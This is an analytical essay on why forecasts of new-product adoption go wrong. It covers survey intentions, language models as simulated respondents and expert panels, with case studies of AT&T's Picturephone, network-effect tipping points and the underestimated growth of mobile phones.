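Alexander (2008), in *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, measured how a product's newness affects whether people who intend to get it do so. Members of a consumer panel rated entertainment and communication products on how much they let people do new things, how much they required people to change their behaviour, and how uncertain their benefits were. Four months later, 620 people reported on 1,738 intentions to get one of these products within six months. An estimated 28 to 37% of those who intended to get a plasma television, one of the least new products, had done so, compared with 13 to 19% for blogging services, the newest. A forecaster who applied the television rate to blogging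 services would have expected about twice as many adopters as there were.

The gap between newer and more familiar products also widened over the months. In another study, Alexander found that people who intended to get a really new product were less likely to have planned when and where they would get it. They also came across less information about it afterwards and forgot about it faster.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The follow-up came two months before the deadline, so some people still had time to act. When Alexander treated each product, rather than each answer, as one observation, the effect of newness on follow-through was statistically significant only after allowing for price and existing ownership.

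New products also don't get unplanned sales from people who need to replace one they already own. A household that doesn't intend to buy a car may need one when its old car breaks down. This may be why surveys underestimated car purchases but usually overestimate the adoption of new products.

A new product can still sell better than its survey predicted. A steep price cut can bring in households that said they would not buy, although the conversion table gives them almost no weight. People may also underestimate how useful they will find a device. *The Data Digest*, from Forrester, a research firm that has surveyed device adoption since 1997, reports that consumers are often conservative when they estimate their own use of devices. People said they were hesitant to use wearable devices, but adoption rose as they gained experience with them. The post gives no figures for this error, and estimates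 of use partly reflect how much people use a device rather than whether they first buy one. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who always discounts intentions will sometimes move the forecast in the wrong direction.

### Language models as survey respondents

Companies can now put the same questions to a language model, which takes seconds and costs far less than a survey. Vartanova and colleagues, who used models to rate product attributes, review how well the answers match those of real people. In a 2026 evaluation by Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, the best single model's answers correlated at 0.43 with average human judgements. Two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60 with each other, so the model predicted people's judgements less well than other people's judgements did. A 2026 benchmark by Wang, Li and Lin compared thirteen models with real consumers' reactions, and the best one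 covered 47.8% of the criteria. Those models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, which have since been replaced, so current models may do better.

Other studies in the review found that simulated answers vary too little and change with the wording of the prompt. Too little variation is a serious problem for a sales forecast because a small group of likely buyers can account for a large share of sales. In the cooking machine survey, the 10% of households that answered "definitely will buy" account for 40% of expected sales, and a model that moves answers from the extremes toward the middle would undercount them. Asking a model a thousand times may not help, because its errors tend to repeat. Its training data may also include how an older product fared, so tests on past products can overstate how well it would forecast sales of new ones.

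Even a model that reproduced a survey perfectly would only reproduce what people say they will buy. The forecaster would still need rates for converting stated intentions into purchases, and the existing rates come from human respondents.

### Expert panels and the products companies choose

Experts can take into account a competitor's plans or a coming fall in component costs, which consumers know little about. *Demand Forecasting* (2012) sorts forecasting methods into 17 categories, 12 of which rely mainly on the judgement of experts or consumers. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. Similar panels now make forecasts about AI.

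Experts are often too sure of their forecasts, as Kahn and Wiener apparently were about their list of innovations for 2000. Their forecasts of new products can also be too high on average even if the experts are not inclined to optimism, as Feiler and Tong showed in experiments published in 2022.

Suppose a company has twenty product ideas, each of which would sell 1 million units. By chance, its panel forecasts 2 million for ten of them and 0.5 million for the other ten. The average log error is zero, so the panel is unbiased. But the company launches only the ten with the high forecasts, and each sells half of what the panel forecast. A second panel with independent errors would forecast 0.5 million for about half of those ten, which would give the company some warning.

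The company must then combine the two forecasts. In five experiments, Roggeveen and Johar found that managers who were given two sales projections compared each with the range of sales they had in mind, and gave weight to the one that seemed more plausible. This biased their estimates. A correct forecast of unusually high or low sales could lose influence because it was surprising.

### Forecasts from companies with a stake in the result

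Sellers, consultancies and research firms publish many of the market forecasts that investors and journalists quote. Sellers gain if customers and investors expect their market to grow. Consultancies that advise companies on entering a market, and research firms that sell reports about it, gain if clients think the market is important. But these incentives don't prove that a particular forecast is inflated. Forecasts for launched products would tend to be too high even if everyone involved were impartial, because companies launch the products with the best forecasts.

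There is better evidence that sellers' figures spread without much checking. In the late 1990s UUNET, which sold internet capacity, estimated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the estimate in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. That same year Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, both then at AT&T's research labs, estimated that traffic was only about doubling each year. Projecting the faster rate for three years would have overestimated traffic by a factor of about 250. UUNET's estimate had some basis, since Odlyzko and Coffman thought traffic had grown roughly tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996.

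Outsiders also usually take launch dates from the seller. Bayus, Jain and Rao reported in 2001 that 47% of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 were more than three months late. A market forecast that relies on announced dates will have the same timing error.

Sellers often believe their own forecasts and lose money when those forecasts are wrong. Alexander retells the story of GO Corporation, which developed a pen-operated computer in the late 1980s and raised $75 million from investors. It could have concentrated on a lucrative part of its market but pursued a larger market that developed too slowly. After six years it had, in the words of its founder Jerry Kaplan, "a great product that doesn't sell", and it soon went out of business.

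Research firms also have a reason to be accurate when clients can check their work. A company that pays for a first-year sales forecast will know within about a year how accurate it was, and BASES depends on comparing intentions with later purchases. A published forecast of a market's size in ten years can't be checked that soon. Measuring how much publishers' interests affect their forecasts would require comparing forecasts of the same product for the same date from publishers with and without a stake in it.

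Optimistic forecasts can also be useful. Suppose the cooking machine is worth buying only if shops stock its ingredients, and shops will stock them only if they expect 5 million owners. A forecast of 10 million could create sales if the shops believed it, while a forecast of 1 million could prevent them. The semiconductor industry openly did something similar from the 1990s, publishing roadmaps with dates for each new generation of chips so that equipment makers could have their machines ready in time.

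A number published for this purpose is partly a target. Reaching only half of a target may be a good result if the product would otherwise have failed, although the error ratio is still 2. But shops that stocked ingredients for 10 million owners lose money if there are only 5 million. A publisher that intends a number as a target should therefore label it as one and say separately what it expects.

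## The videophone: a product that needs other users and changes how people are seen

A videophone is useful only for calling other people who have one. When AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, forecast sales of its Picturephone, it was therefore also forecasting how useful the product would be. The forecasts were hundreds or thousands of times too high. Video calling became common decades later, on devices that people had mostly bought for other reasons.

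### The Picturephone's forecasts and sales

AT&T demonstrated the Picturephone at the 1964 New York World's Fair, where visitors could call a similar exhibit at Disneyland. It opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington the same year. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, and both callers had to make an appointment and go to a booth. AT&T closed the booths in 1970, long after customers had lost interest, according to Big Think, which cites research by the communications scholar Hannah Spaulding.

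On 1 July 1970 the company launched a new model for offices and homes, starting in Pittsburgh. It had a black-and-white screen about five inches square and needed three pairs of telephone wires instead of one. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* gives the price as $160 a month, plus a charge for extra minutes. Customers could not yet make long-distance video calls.

Very few sets were sold. In a March 1972 speech quoted in *The Perils Of Market Research*, Julius Molnar, the executive vice president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, said Pittsburgh had eight paying customers with 30 sets. He said Chicago, where the service had started in 1971, had 46 customers with 166 sets and another 128 on order, after a sales campaign that included a 50% discount. NYU Poly Archives puts Chicago's peak at 453 sets in early 1973, a figure from an auction catalogue. That fits Molnar's numbers and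 the recollection of A. Michael Noll, an engineer who worked at Bell Labs and AT&T, that total sales were "only a few hundred". With Pittsburgh included, the peak was probably about 500 sets.

Company officials had predicted far more:

| Forecast date | Forecast subscribers | Forecast divided by the peak of about 500 sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 1980 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| Mid-1980s | 3 million | 6,000 |

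The table compares each forecast with the peak because AT&T withdrew the service in 1973, before any of the forecast dates. It also counts each set as one subscriber. Chicago's customers averaged 3.6 sets each, so if the officials were counting customers, the first ratio would be about 700. *When Media Are New*, Carey and Elton's history of communication technologies, gives the forecast for the mid-1980s as 2 million units, which is still 4,000 times the peak. Carey and Elton estimate that the Picturephone cost AT&T half a billion dollars, or about $1 million for each set in use at the peak. Noll gives the same total.

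AT&T wrote that with "perhaps one million sets in use", the service might be a billion-dollar business by 1980. That implies an expected price of $1,000 per set per year, or $83 a month, roughly half the launch price. The Chicago discount would have brought the price close to this level, and it attracted a few dozen customers. AT&T's error therefore went beyond failing to foresee a high price.

### How a network can fail to start

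A network effect is an increase in a product's value to each user as more people use it. *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (Rohlfs, 1974) explains how a product with a network effect can fail even when most people would gladly pay for it. Rohlfs was an economist at Bell Labs, and his main example was a video service, according to *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011).

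In the simplest version of the model, person *i* would pay up to *w* if everyone else subscribed, and proportionally less if only a fraction *f* did. At a price *p*, that person subscribes if:

$$w_i f \ge p$$

Suppose a city has 100,000 offices. Their values of *w* are spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month, and the service costs $16. If 25% of offices subscribe, the service is worth its price to any office with a *w* of at least $64, since a quarter of $64 is $16. That describes 36% of offices, so more will join. If only 19% subscribe, an office needs a *w* of at least $84, which only about 16% have, so some subscribers will leave. Repeating the calculation gives two very different histories:

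| Round | Starting from 19% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 36% |
| 2 | 0% | 56% |
| 3 | 0% | 71% |
| 4 | 0% | 78% |
| Eventually | 0% | 80% |

The price and the preferences are the same in both columns. With *p* written as a fraction of $100, subscriptions stop changing at zero or at:

$$f = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4p}}{2}$$

For *p* = 0.16, this gives 20% and 80%. Zero and 80% are stable, because a small change in the number of subscribers soon reverses itself. But 20% is a tipping point, or critical mass, above which the network grows unaided and below which it collapses. Cutting the price to $9 lowers the critical mass to 10%. Above $25, every network collapses. At $26, for example, 74% of offices would pay if all the others subscribed. The rest leave, which makes the service less valuable to those that remain, so more of them leave.

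This is a problem for the forecasting methods in the earlier sections. In the Bass model, early adopters always bring in more adopters until the whole market has bought, but early videophone adopters may give up. Surveys can also mislead. If respondents imagine that everyone has a videophone, 84% of offices will truthfully say they would pay $16, but the network may still never get past its first few subscribers.

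The 20% figure depends on the assumption that everyone is equally worth calling. Most people call a small circle, and Rohlfs also modelled populations made up of groups. If two people want to talk only to each other, two sets are enough. A seller can therefore start by giving a close-knit group free service for a while, or set a low price and raise it as the network grows. Rohlfs warned that reaching the best outcome might still require "ruinous (albeit temporary)" promotional costs. The Swedish manufacturer L. M. Ericsson planned for such groups in the early 1970s, expecting companies to use videophones within a single site at first and link their sites later. But after trials it decided that a launch was not worthwhile.

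### What AT&T's own research had found

AT&T had years of evidence before the launch. A market research agency interviewed the visitors who tried the Picturephone in 1964, according to the Early Television Museum's *Bell Systems Picturephones*. In early 1969, AT&T placed 41 sets in the Pittsburgh and New York offices of Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer. *The Picture of the Future*, the May/June 1969 special issue of Bell Labs' magazine, describes the users as enthusiastic.

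Every user in the Westinghouse trial could call 40 colleagues from the first day, so the service already had a critical mass of users. The trial also linked sets in the two cities, whereas Pittsburgh's customers in 1970 could make video calls only within the local area. The trial users' enthusiasm was therefore weak evidence that a company would pay to be one of the first eight subscribers.

In the same issue, Molnar reported that most people reacted to the Picturephone either by imagining using it to show objects or documents or by worrying about how they would look. Molnar thought both reactions would fade once the novelty wore off, because regular users had come to value seeing the other person's face. But these regular users worked at Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters. Molnar also predicted that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication and make many trips unnecessary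 before the end of the century.

Noll gave a harsher account of the research in a 1992 New York Times article, quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*. He wrote that AT&T's studies had shown that people did not want the product, and that businesses mostly needed a way to send graphics. The Picturephone was poor at this. Its designers had optimised it for faces, and it displayed text badly. Trial users quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The Echo of Innovation* complained that they could not easily discuss large tables of statistics unless both sides already had copies.

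Noll also claimed that once top managers commit to a product, large companies distort market research to show only the positive findings. This is one former insider's recollection, written two decades later, but Molnar's article independently shows that a senior executive knew about both objections before the launch and expected them to disappear.

### Price, empty networks, and the wish not to be seen

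High cost is the most obvious explanation for the failure. The video part of a call used about 300 times as much bandwidth as the sound, and few households could have afforded $160 a month. AT&T tried a cheaper product in 1992, the VideoPhone 2500. *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992), written just before its release, describes it as a colour model that cost $1,499 and worked over an ordinary telephone line. Even without adjusting for inflation, that was less than the price of ten months of Picturephone service. The paper predicts that picture quality and price would be the most critical issues.

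The VideoPhone 2500 also sold poorly, despite the price cuts and rental offers that NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500* describes. Its sales don't isolate the effect of price, because its picture was also worse than the Picturephone's. The screen measured 3.3 inches diagonally and showed at most ten frames a second, or two at its sharpest setting, compared with 30 on the Picturephone. AT&T advertised it to families as a way for grandparents to see their grandchildren, but a family needed two, which cost about $3,000.

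Buyers of both products also had few people to call. Some trials got around this by connecting everyone who needed to talk, but that was not always enough. In Phoenix, Arizona, Picturephones linked the courts, the probation offices, the jail and the public defender's office. Carey and Elton report that lawyers and prisoners used them heavily and that the city was ready to pay to keep the system, but AT&T had by then concluded that the wider market was too small. In a Chicago hospital system, staff used the sets mainly as a hotline, and the sets were gone the day the government funding ended.

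Others blame the videophone's failure on the camera. In the 1960s a writer in the Atlanta Journal worried that people would have to be "dressed and shaved at any hour from 6 a.m. to midnight" in case someone called. When Noll later polled lecture audiences, some people wanted to see the person they were calling, very few wanted to be seen, and a number said they would pay extra not to have video. But the polls were informal, Noll was a known critic of the product, and he asked about video on telephone calls in general rather than on a call to a particular person. Customers could make a voice-only call or switch off the picture, but some worried about what the other person would think they were hiding.

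Noll argues in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that technology and cost had little to do with the videophone's failure. Most people had little need to see the other person, so video added little to a telephone call and for some users made it worse. Carey and Elton support this with laboratory experiments in which sound alone was often as effective as video for business purposes. They also cite an industry observer's guess that North American office workers did 500 to 1,000 times as much audioconferencing as videoconferencing. A person on an audio call can walk around, look for a document or read email unseen.

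*Prospects for video telephony*, a reply to Noll, argued that he had overstated his case. It cited field trials in which people kept using videophones, and predicted that people would use them at home mainly for routine social calls. Noll's argument is strongest for business calls, where the voice carries most of the information, and weaker for a call to a two-year-old.

These explanations are compatible, and Rohlfs's model shows how price and discomfort can together prevent adoption that neither would prevent alone. Suppose that being on camera bothers every office as much as paying another $10 a month. A price of $16 then deters offices as much as a price of $26 would, which is above the $25 limit, so no network can survive. Without the discomfort, the network could reach 80% of offices at $16. With the discomfort but a free service, it could reach 89%. In either case, the network would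 still have to reach its critical mass.

### Whether the Picturephone was a failure at all

In *Picturephone and the information age* (2003), the historian Kenneth Lipartito rejects the usual view of the project as a dead end and treats it as an early step toward later networks. A passage quoted in *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003) describes the idea behind it as a single network for "data, voice, text, graphics, and video". Bell Labs' 1969 articles support this. The engineers planned to carry computer data over the same network at about a million bits per second, and users in the Westinghouse trial could already look up information on a computer by pressing the telephone's buttons.

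The engineers did foresee a network for many media, but it is much less clear that they helped create the one people now use. The internet grew out of ARPANET, a government-funded network that divided data into packets, whereas the Picturephone network set up a separate path for each call. Lipartito's argument also concerns the value of the work, not the accuracy of the forecast. AT&T could have learned a great deal from the project and still overestimated its subscribers by a factor of hundreds.

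### What changed when video calling spread

Video calling did not spread when the equipment became cheap around 2000, so price was not the only obstacle. The computer engineer Gordon Bell bet that it would be everywhere on personal computers within five years, and explained in *The Lack of PC-based Video-Telephony* (2002) how he lost. Camera parts cost about $20, and many cameras worked with computers that were several years old, but few people made video calls. Skype and similar services later offered them free over the internet. Japanese mobile phones had the feature from 2001, but hardly anyone seemed to use it. Carey and Elton, writing around 2009, found that videophones still mattered very little for everyday communication.

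Using them was still inconvenient, though. Both people had to be at a computer, online, and using the same service. The picture was often worse than the 1970 Picturephone's, and video drained a mobile phone's battery. In 2010 Apple added FaceTime, its video calling service, to the iPhone. As smartphones with front cameras became common, more people already carried a videophone, which they had bought to make calls, send messages and use the internet, so they didn't need to persuade a relative to buy one too. In terms of Rohlfs's model, the extra price had fallen to almost nothing and the network had passed its critical mass before most of its members made a video call.

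Even before this, people minded being seen less in some settings. Carey and Elton describe a shop in New York that charged Ecuadorian immigrants $1.50 a minute for video calls to their families, and soldiers in Iraq who used video to talk to relatives at home. These people accepted the camera, and some paid well for it, because they could not visit. The same person could welcome a call like these and dread an unexpected video call from an employer, in 1970 as easily as today. Video calling could therefore succeed later without a change in how people feel about being seen on every call, because they can send a message first, choose video for some calls and use voice or text for the rest.

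Noll had compared a video call with a voice call, but during the pandemic that began in 2020, many people had to compare it with not seeing their colleagues or family at all. Business use of video had also jumped after the attacks of September 2001, during the SARS outbreak of 2003 and after a foiled plot against airliners in 2006, but each time it soon fell back. The disruption in 2020 lasted much longer, and far more people already had the equipment. The surge in video calls is poor evidence that people had stopped minding the camera, since many had no choice. A better test would be how often people turn the camera on when a voice call would do as well.

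The reluctance to be seen was real, but it depended on the caller, the occasion and the alternative, so it was not a fixed limit on adoption. Nobody can say how much of the later growth came from weaker reluctance, because over the same years calls became cheaper, more people were within reach and the devices became more convenient.

### An error of timing and form

The type of error AT&T made depends on whether its forecast is treated as one about the Picturephone or about video calling in general. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* separates the failure of one product, such as the Picturephone, from the failure of video telephony, which would require every such product to fail. For the Picturephone alone, the error was one of level, because sales never recovered. For video calling, the forecast was wrong in timing and form. Far more people eventually made video calls than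 the 3 million subscribers AT&T expected by the mid-1980s, but they began about 25 years after that date and used general-purpose phones and computers.

AT&T's research had found demand for graphics, but expecting the videophone to meet it was an error of form too. Businesses instead used the fax machine, which sent documents over an ordinary telephone line. Molnar's larger prediction, that video would displace other means of communication before 2000, was also an error of level. People still type messages and make voice calls even though video costs them nothing extra.

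In 1992 Larry Roberts, one of the creators of ARPANET, predicted that video conferencing would not be appreciable until 2005, according to a later account by Gordon Bell collected by Elon University. He was fairly close, and Noll's scepticism that year held up for nearly two decades. But after so many failures, some forecasters became too cautious. Carey and Elton, who knew the record of failure well, listed several ways in which video calling might still catch on, including on mobile phones, but wrote that they "would not place bets" on any of them. FaceTime appeared about a year later. The earlier failures had all involved special equipment, a bad picture or a small network, so they were a poor guide to what would happen once millions of people carried a good camera.

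## Mobile phones and smartphones: forecasts that held the price, the product and the buyer fixed

The first person to buy a mobile phone could call anyone with an ordinary telephone, so mobile phones did not have the videophone's problem of an empty network. American forecasters still expected few people to have one. The best-known estimate, from the early 1980s, was that the United States would have 900,000 subscribers in 2000. It had about 109 million, about 120 times the forecast (an error ratio of 0.008).

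### Where the 900,000 came from

According to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in 1980 how big the mobile phone market might become, and McKinsey answered 900,000. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in the mid-1990s, attribute the number to AT&T's Bell Labs. In a third version, Craig McCaw, a cable television owner who later built the country's largest mobile network, found the number in an AT&T document in 1981. The three versions are compatible, since a consultant's estimate could easily end up in a client's document. A newsletter, So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, turns the number into a forecast for the whole world.

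All the versions connect the figure with AT&T, and it was in print by the mid-1990s. None quotes the original document, so it is unclear what price and kind of phone the estimate assumed, or whether it was one of several scenarios. The reported outcome also varies. RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008) gives 97 million subscribers for 2000, which matches the industry association's count for June of that year, while 109 million matches its count for December.

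The 900,000 forecast wasn't typical of its time either, and is probably famous because it was the worst. *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a case study by Davis from the late 1980s, puts the conventional estimate when companies first applied for licences at 2% of the population, which would be 5.6 million people in 2000. In early 1984 Donald Porter, the marketing director of a smaller telephone company, predicted "over 2 million subscribers by the end of this century", which RCR Wireless News says seemed boastful. These two forecasts were too low by factors of about 20 and 50.

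There is no good evidence that the estimate made AT&T give up mobile phones when the government broke up the company in 1984, as some retellings claim, though low expectations clearly played a part. Gregson (2001), in *Breaking Ma Bell*, treats that account as one of several competing stories. In others, AT&T wanted to strengthen its position in other businesses, or believed the government would not let it keep the licences. Michael Altschul, a government lawyer on the case, recalled that the settlement did not mention mobile phones. When a reporter asked about them at the press conference, AT&T's executives conferred and decided that the local telephone companies would get them. One of AT&T's lawyers remembered that "no one thought there was any future in this cellular stuff". AT&T returned to the business in 1994 by buying McCaw's company for $11.5 billion.

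### What forecasters could see around 1980

Mobile telephones had existed in the United States since 1946, but each city had only a few radio channels for them. In 1976 the Bell System had 545 mobile customers in New York and 3,700 people on a waiting list (Steinbock 2003, *Introduction*). A growth curve fitted to those customer numbers would have reflected the limit on channels rather than demand. Even the waiting list probably understated demand, because few people will join a list that may never move. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* explains that doctors and others with an urgent need got priority, so an ordinary applicant's place could get worse over time. Mobile telephony looked like a service for an elite partly because operators had to ration it.

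Cellular networks removed this limit by dividing a city into small cells and reusing the same channels in many of them. AT&T tested one in Chicago from January 1979, with ten cells and about 2,000 customers. The trial measured how demand varied with the price and the type of phone, but Davis writes that its purpose was to predict how far the service would spread among different types of business. The estimate of 2% of the population came from this trial.

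Costs also seemed to be rising. Between 1970 and 1982 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, cut the radio spectrum planned for each network from 64 to 20 megahertz. AT&T estimated that this would raise the cost per user, excluding the phone, from about $650 to $1,600. When the service opened in 1983, a phone cost around $3,000 and monthly bills could reach $200, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Chicago goes cellular*.

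Most early mobile phones were built into cars. Motorola had demonstrated a hand-held one in 1973, but Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone* describes the demonstration as basically a stunt to influence the regulator, and says that nobody at Motorola, AT&T or the FCC expected many consumers to pay for a personal telephone and carry it around. Martin Cooper, who led the project, recalls in TechRadar's *How the cell phone changed lives... by its inventor* that he found Motorola's internal sales forecast for portable phones "totally unacceptable".

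It was reasonable to expect a small market for a $3,000 car phone, but the product, its price and its buyers soon changed. Sheth and Sisodia report that a hand-held phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and that the cheapest cost under $100 a decade later. The average subscriber's monthly bill fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70. Personal users bought 25% of the phones sold in 1988, and by 1994 they made up 47% of customers, slightly more than business users.

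### Why correcting one assumption is not enough

An invented example shows how price, product and buyer combine. Suppose a country has 5 million business travellers and 195 million other adults. In each group, the share of people willing to pay at least *p* dollars a month is:

$$\text{share} = e^{-p/v}$$

Here *v* is the average amount that people in the group would pay. It is $125 for business travellers, whether for a car phone or a pocket phone. For everyone else it is $20 for a car phone and $50 for a pocket phone, which they can use in many more places.

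At $200 a month, 20% of the business travellers will buy a car phone, because *e* to the power of −1.6 is 0.20. That makes 1 million subscribers. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Product and people counted | $200 a month | $40 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Car phone, business travellers only | 1.0 million | 3.6 million |
| Car phone, all adults | 1.0 million | 30 million |
| Pocket phone, all adults | 4.6 million | 91 million |

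Starting from a forecast of 1 million, a forecaster who foresees the lower price but still counts only business travellers gets 3.6 million. One who counts everybody but keeps the price and the car phone still gets 1 million, because almost nobody else will pay $200. One who foresees the pocket phone and its wider public, but not the lower price, gets 4.6 million. With all three changes the total is 91 million, far more than the sum of the separate effects.

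This may be why AT&T's trial did not help more. A price experiment among businesses can be accurate and still reveal little about how people who would not consider the product at its current price would respond. A survey of the general public in 1980 might not have helped much either, unless it had described a cheap, pocket-sized phone. Respondents would have had to imagine a product that no company could yet make.

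At least one forecast anticipated falling prices. A Fortune article from the mid-1980s, copied on the phone forum Esato, predicted nearly a million subscribers by 1990 in the eight metropolitan areas that then had service, even on the "unlikely assumption" that costs would not fall. Because the article considered that assumption unlikely, its number was more like a minimum. The forecast can't be compared with a national total because it covers only those eight areas, and service soon reached hundreds more.

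Regulators partly determined how far and how fast prices fell. The FCC at first licensed only two operators in each area. Sheth and Sisodia cite a 1993 finding by congressional investigators that in at least two thirds of areas the two charged almost the same prices. The FCC began auctioning spectrum to new competitors in 1995, and RCR Wireless News describes constant price battles around the turn of the century. So to predict the price of a call in 2000, a forecaster in 1984 had to anticipate government decisions as well as the cost of electronics.

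### Forecasts that stayed low during the boom

Forecasts for the first few months were fairly accurate. Davis reports a survey of 27 new American networks, which had 14% more subscribers after six months than their operators had forecast. Los Angeles had nearly twice as many subscribers as initially estimated in that time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

Compucon, the firm that made the survey, then raised its five-year projections. For the largest markets it expected 21,200 subscribers after one year and 90,900 after five, with nearly constant growth of 15,000 to 19,000 a year. But the national total doubled in 1986, from 340,000 to 680,000, partly because new cities were getting service. It passed 900,000 in 1987, thirteen years before the target date of the famous forecast.

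In 1993, ten years after the launch, analysts joked about how wrong the early forecasts had been, but their new forecasts were also too low (trade press review reprinted in Hill, 2020, *#TBT*). They expected 25 million subscribers by 1997, a number the industry had already reached by 1995, according to an FCC document from that year. Also in 1995, the consultancy EMCI forecast 80 million users by 2000, including those of the newer digital networks (RCR Wireless News, *60 million plus people will subscribe to cellular by 2000, EMCI predicts*).

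| Forecast made | Forecast for the United States | Actual subscribers | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980 (AT&T, Bell Labs or McKinsey) | 0.9 million in 2000 | 109 million | 0.008 |
| 1984 (Porter) | over 2 million in 2000 | 109 million | 0.02 |
| 1993 (analysts) | 25 million in 1997 | 55 million | 0.45 |
| 1995 (EMCI) | 80 million in 2000 | 109 million | 0.73 |

The errors shrank, but the later forecasters had to look only four or five years ahead and already knew that ordinary people were buying phones.

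The same thing happened outside the United States. Kelly (1996), in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, collected forecasts that the trade press had published in 1991 and 1992 and compared them with what had happened since. Kelly was an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. GSM in the table is the digital standard that European countries had agreed on:

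| Forecast from 1991–92 | Publisher | Outcome by 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million GSM subscribers in Europe by 1995 | BIS Strategic Decisions | over 7 million by mid-1995 |
| 11.5, 16 or 20 million mobile subscribers in Europe by 2000 | EMCI, ETCO, PA Consulting | over 19 million by mid-1995 |
| 100 million subscribers worldwide by 2000 | Motorola | probably over 75 million by the end of 1995 |
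| Growth of 15% a year | Economic Services | 48.8% a year worldwide from 1991 to 1995 |

Kelly wrote too early to know how large the errors for 2000 would be. According to Steinbock, the United States had 15.5% of the world's subscribers at the end of 2000 and Western Europe had 36.8%. The United States had 109 million subscribers, so these shares imply about 700 million worldwide and 260 million in Western Europe. Motorola's forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 7, and the three European forecasts were too low by factors of about 13 to 23.

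An error in a forecast growth rate compounds each year. In four years, a market grows to 1.7 times its original size at 15% a year and to 4.9 times at 48.8%, so a forecast that assumed the lower rate when the market grew at the higher one would be too low by a factor of 2.8.

Kelly also listed the latest forecasts of world subscribers in 2000, all published in 1995. They can now be compared with the estimate of 700 million:

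| Publisher | Forecast for 2000 | Annual growth implied | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | 0.29 |
| EMCI | 246 million | 28.3% | 0.35 |
| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | 0.37 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | 0.43 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | 0.50 |

The highest forecast was half the actual number, and the forecast from Kelly's own organisation was little more than a third of it. EMCI left out some of the newer digital networks, so its forecast would look a little better against a count of the same networks. All five publishers expected subscriber growth to slow from the recent 48.8% a year. Instead, it rose to an average of about 54% a year, taking the total from just under 80 million in 1995 to 700 million in 2000. In 2000 alone, manufacturers sold 412.7 million handsets, according to RCR Wireless News' *#TBT*. Some of those replaced older phones, but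 that is more than any of the five forecasts of total subscribers.

### Kelly's three explanations

Kelly blamed the forecasting errors on a second surge in growth, the change from analogue to digital networks, and the use of mobile phones in place of fixed lines.

Percentage growth in mobile subscriptions slowed until early 1993, as it does on an S-curve, and then sped up again in almost every country. Forecasters who had taken the slowdown as a sign that the market was filling up set their ceilings too low. Kelly found that the causes of the second surge differed from place to place. Hong Kong's operators had run out of capacity and then got more. In the Philippines, new competitors brought prices down. In Japan, new rules for selling handsets and the arrival of new operators helped subscriptions grow from 4.3 million to 8.05 million, mostly among ordinary households. The term "second surge"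 is therefore more a description of how growth looks when supply, price and buyers change partway through than an explanation of it.

Digital technology affected price most directly. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* explains that most of a network's cost is in its cell sites, which could be up to a million dollars each. Digital voice processing fitted three times as many calls into the same spectrum, which eventually cut the cost per user to about a third. GSM also let manufacturers make one kind of phone for many countries. In Germany and Italy, subscriptions grew rapidly only after operators gave up national standards that no other country wanted. But better technology did not always spread quickly. Kelly expected digital networks to grow slowly where many people already had a good analogue phone, and advised forecasters to start from what consumers want.

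Kelly concluded from figures for the five Nordic countries, where mobile phones were most common, that mobile phones were taking the place of fixed lines. Between 1988 and 1992, the number of fixed lines added each year fell from 378,000 to 125,000, and the number of new mobile subscribers rose from 161,000 to 249,000. These figures only partly support the conclusion, since fixed additions fell by 253,000 and mobile additions rose by 88,000. After 1992 both grew, and new mobile subscriptions doubled in successive years. A forecaster who had assumed that the two were competing for a limited number of customers would have underestimated how many people would eventually have mobile phones, since most mobile owners kept a fixed line as well.

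Kelly reports that low forecasts led to handset shortages and poor planning of networks and spectrum. They did little harm to the operators' finances, because companies that had planned for few customers easily met their targets. That may have weakened the pressure to forecast better.

### Smartphones: the category and the winner

A forecast of how many people will buy smartphones can be accurate even if a forecast of which company's phones they will buy is wrong. The famous dismissals of Apple's iPhone in 2007 were mostly about how Apple would fare against other phone makers, not how many people would buy smartphones. John Dvorak, a columnist for MarketWatch, advised Apple to drop the product because established phone makers competed too fiercely. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, told USA Today that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting a significant market share. He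 thought Apple might get 2 or 3% of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year, and hoped to see Microsoft's software on most of the rest.

Ballmer's estimate is hard to score because it had no date. It was too high for 2008, when Apple aimed to sell 10 million phones, or about 1% of the market, and sold nearly 14 million. It was right for 2010, when Apple had about 3% of all phone sales, the top of Ballmer's range. By 2015 Apple had about 12%, at least four times his estimate.

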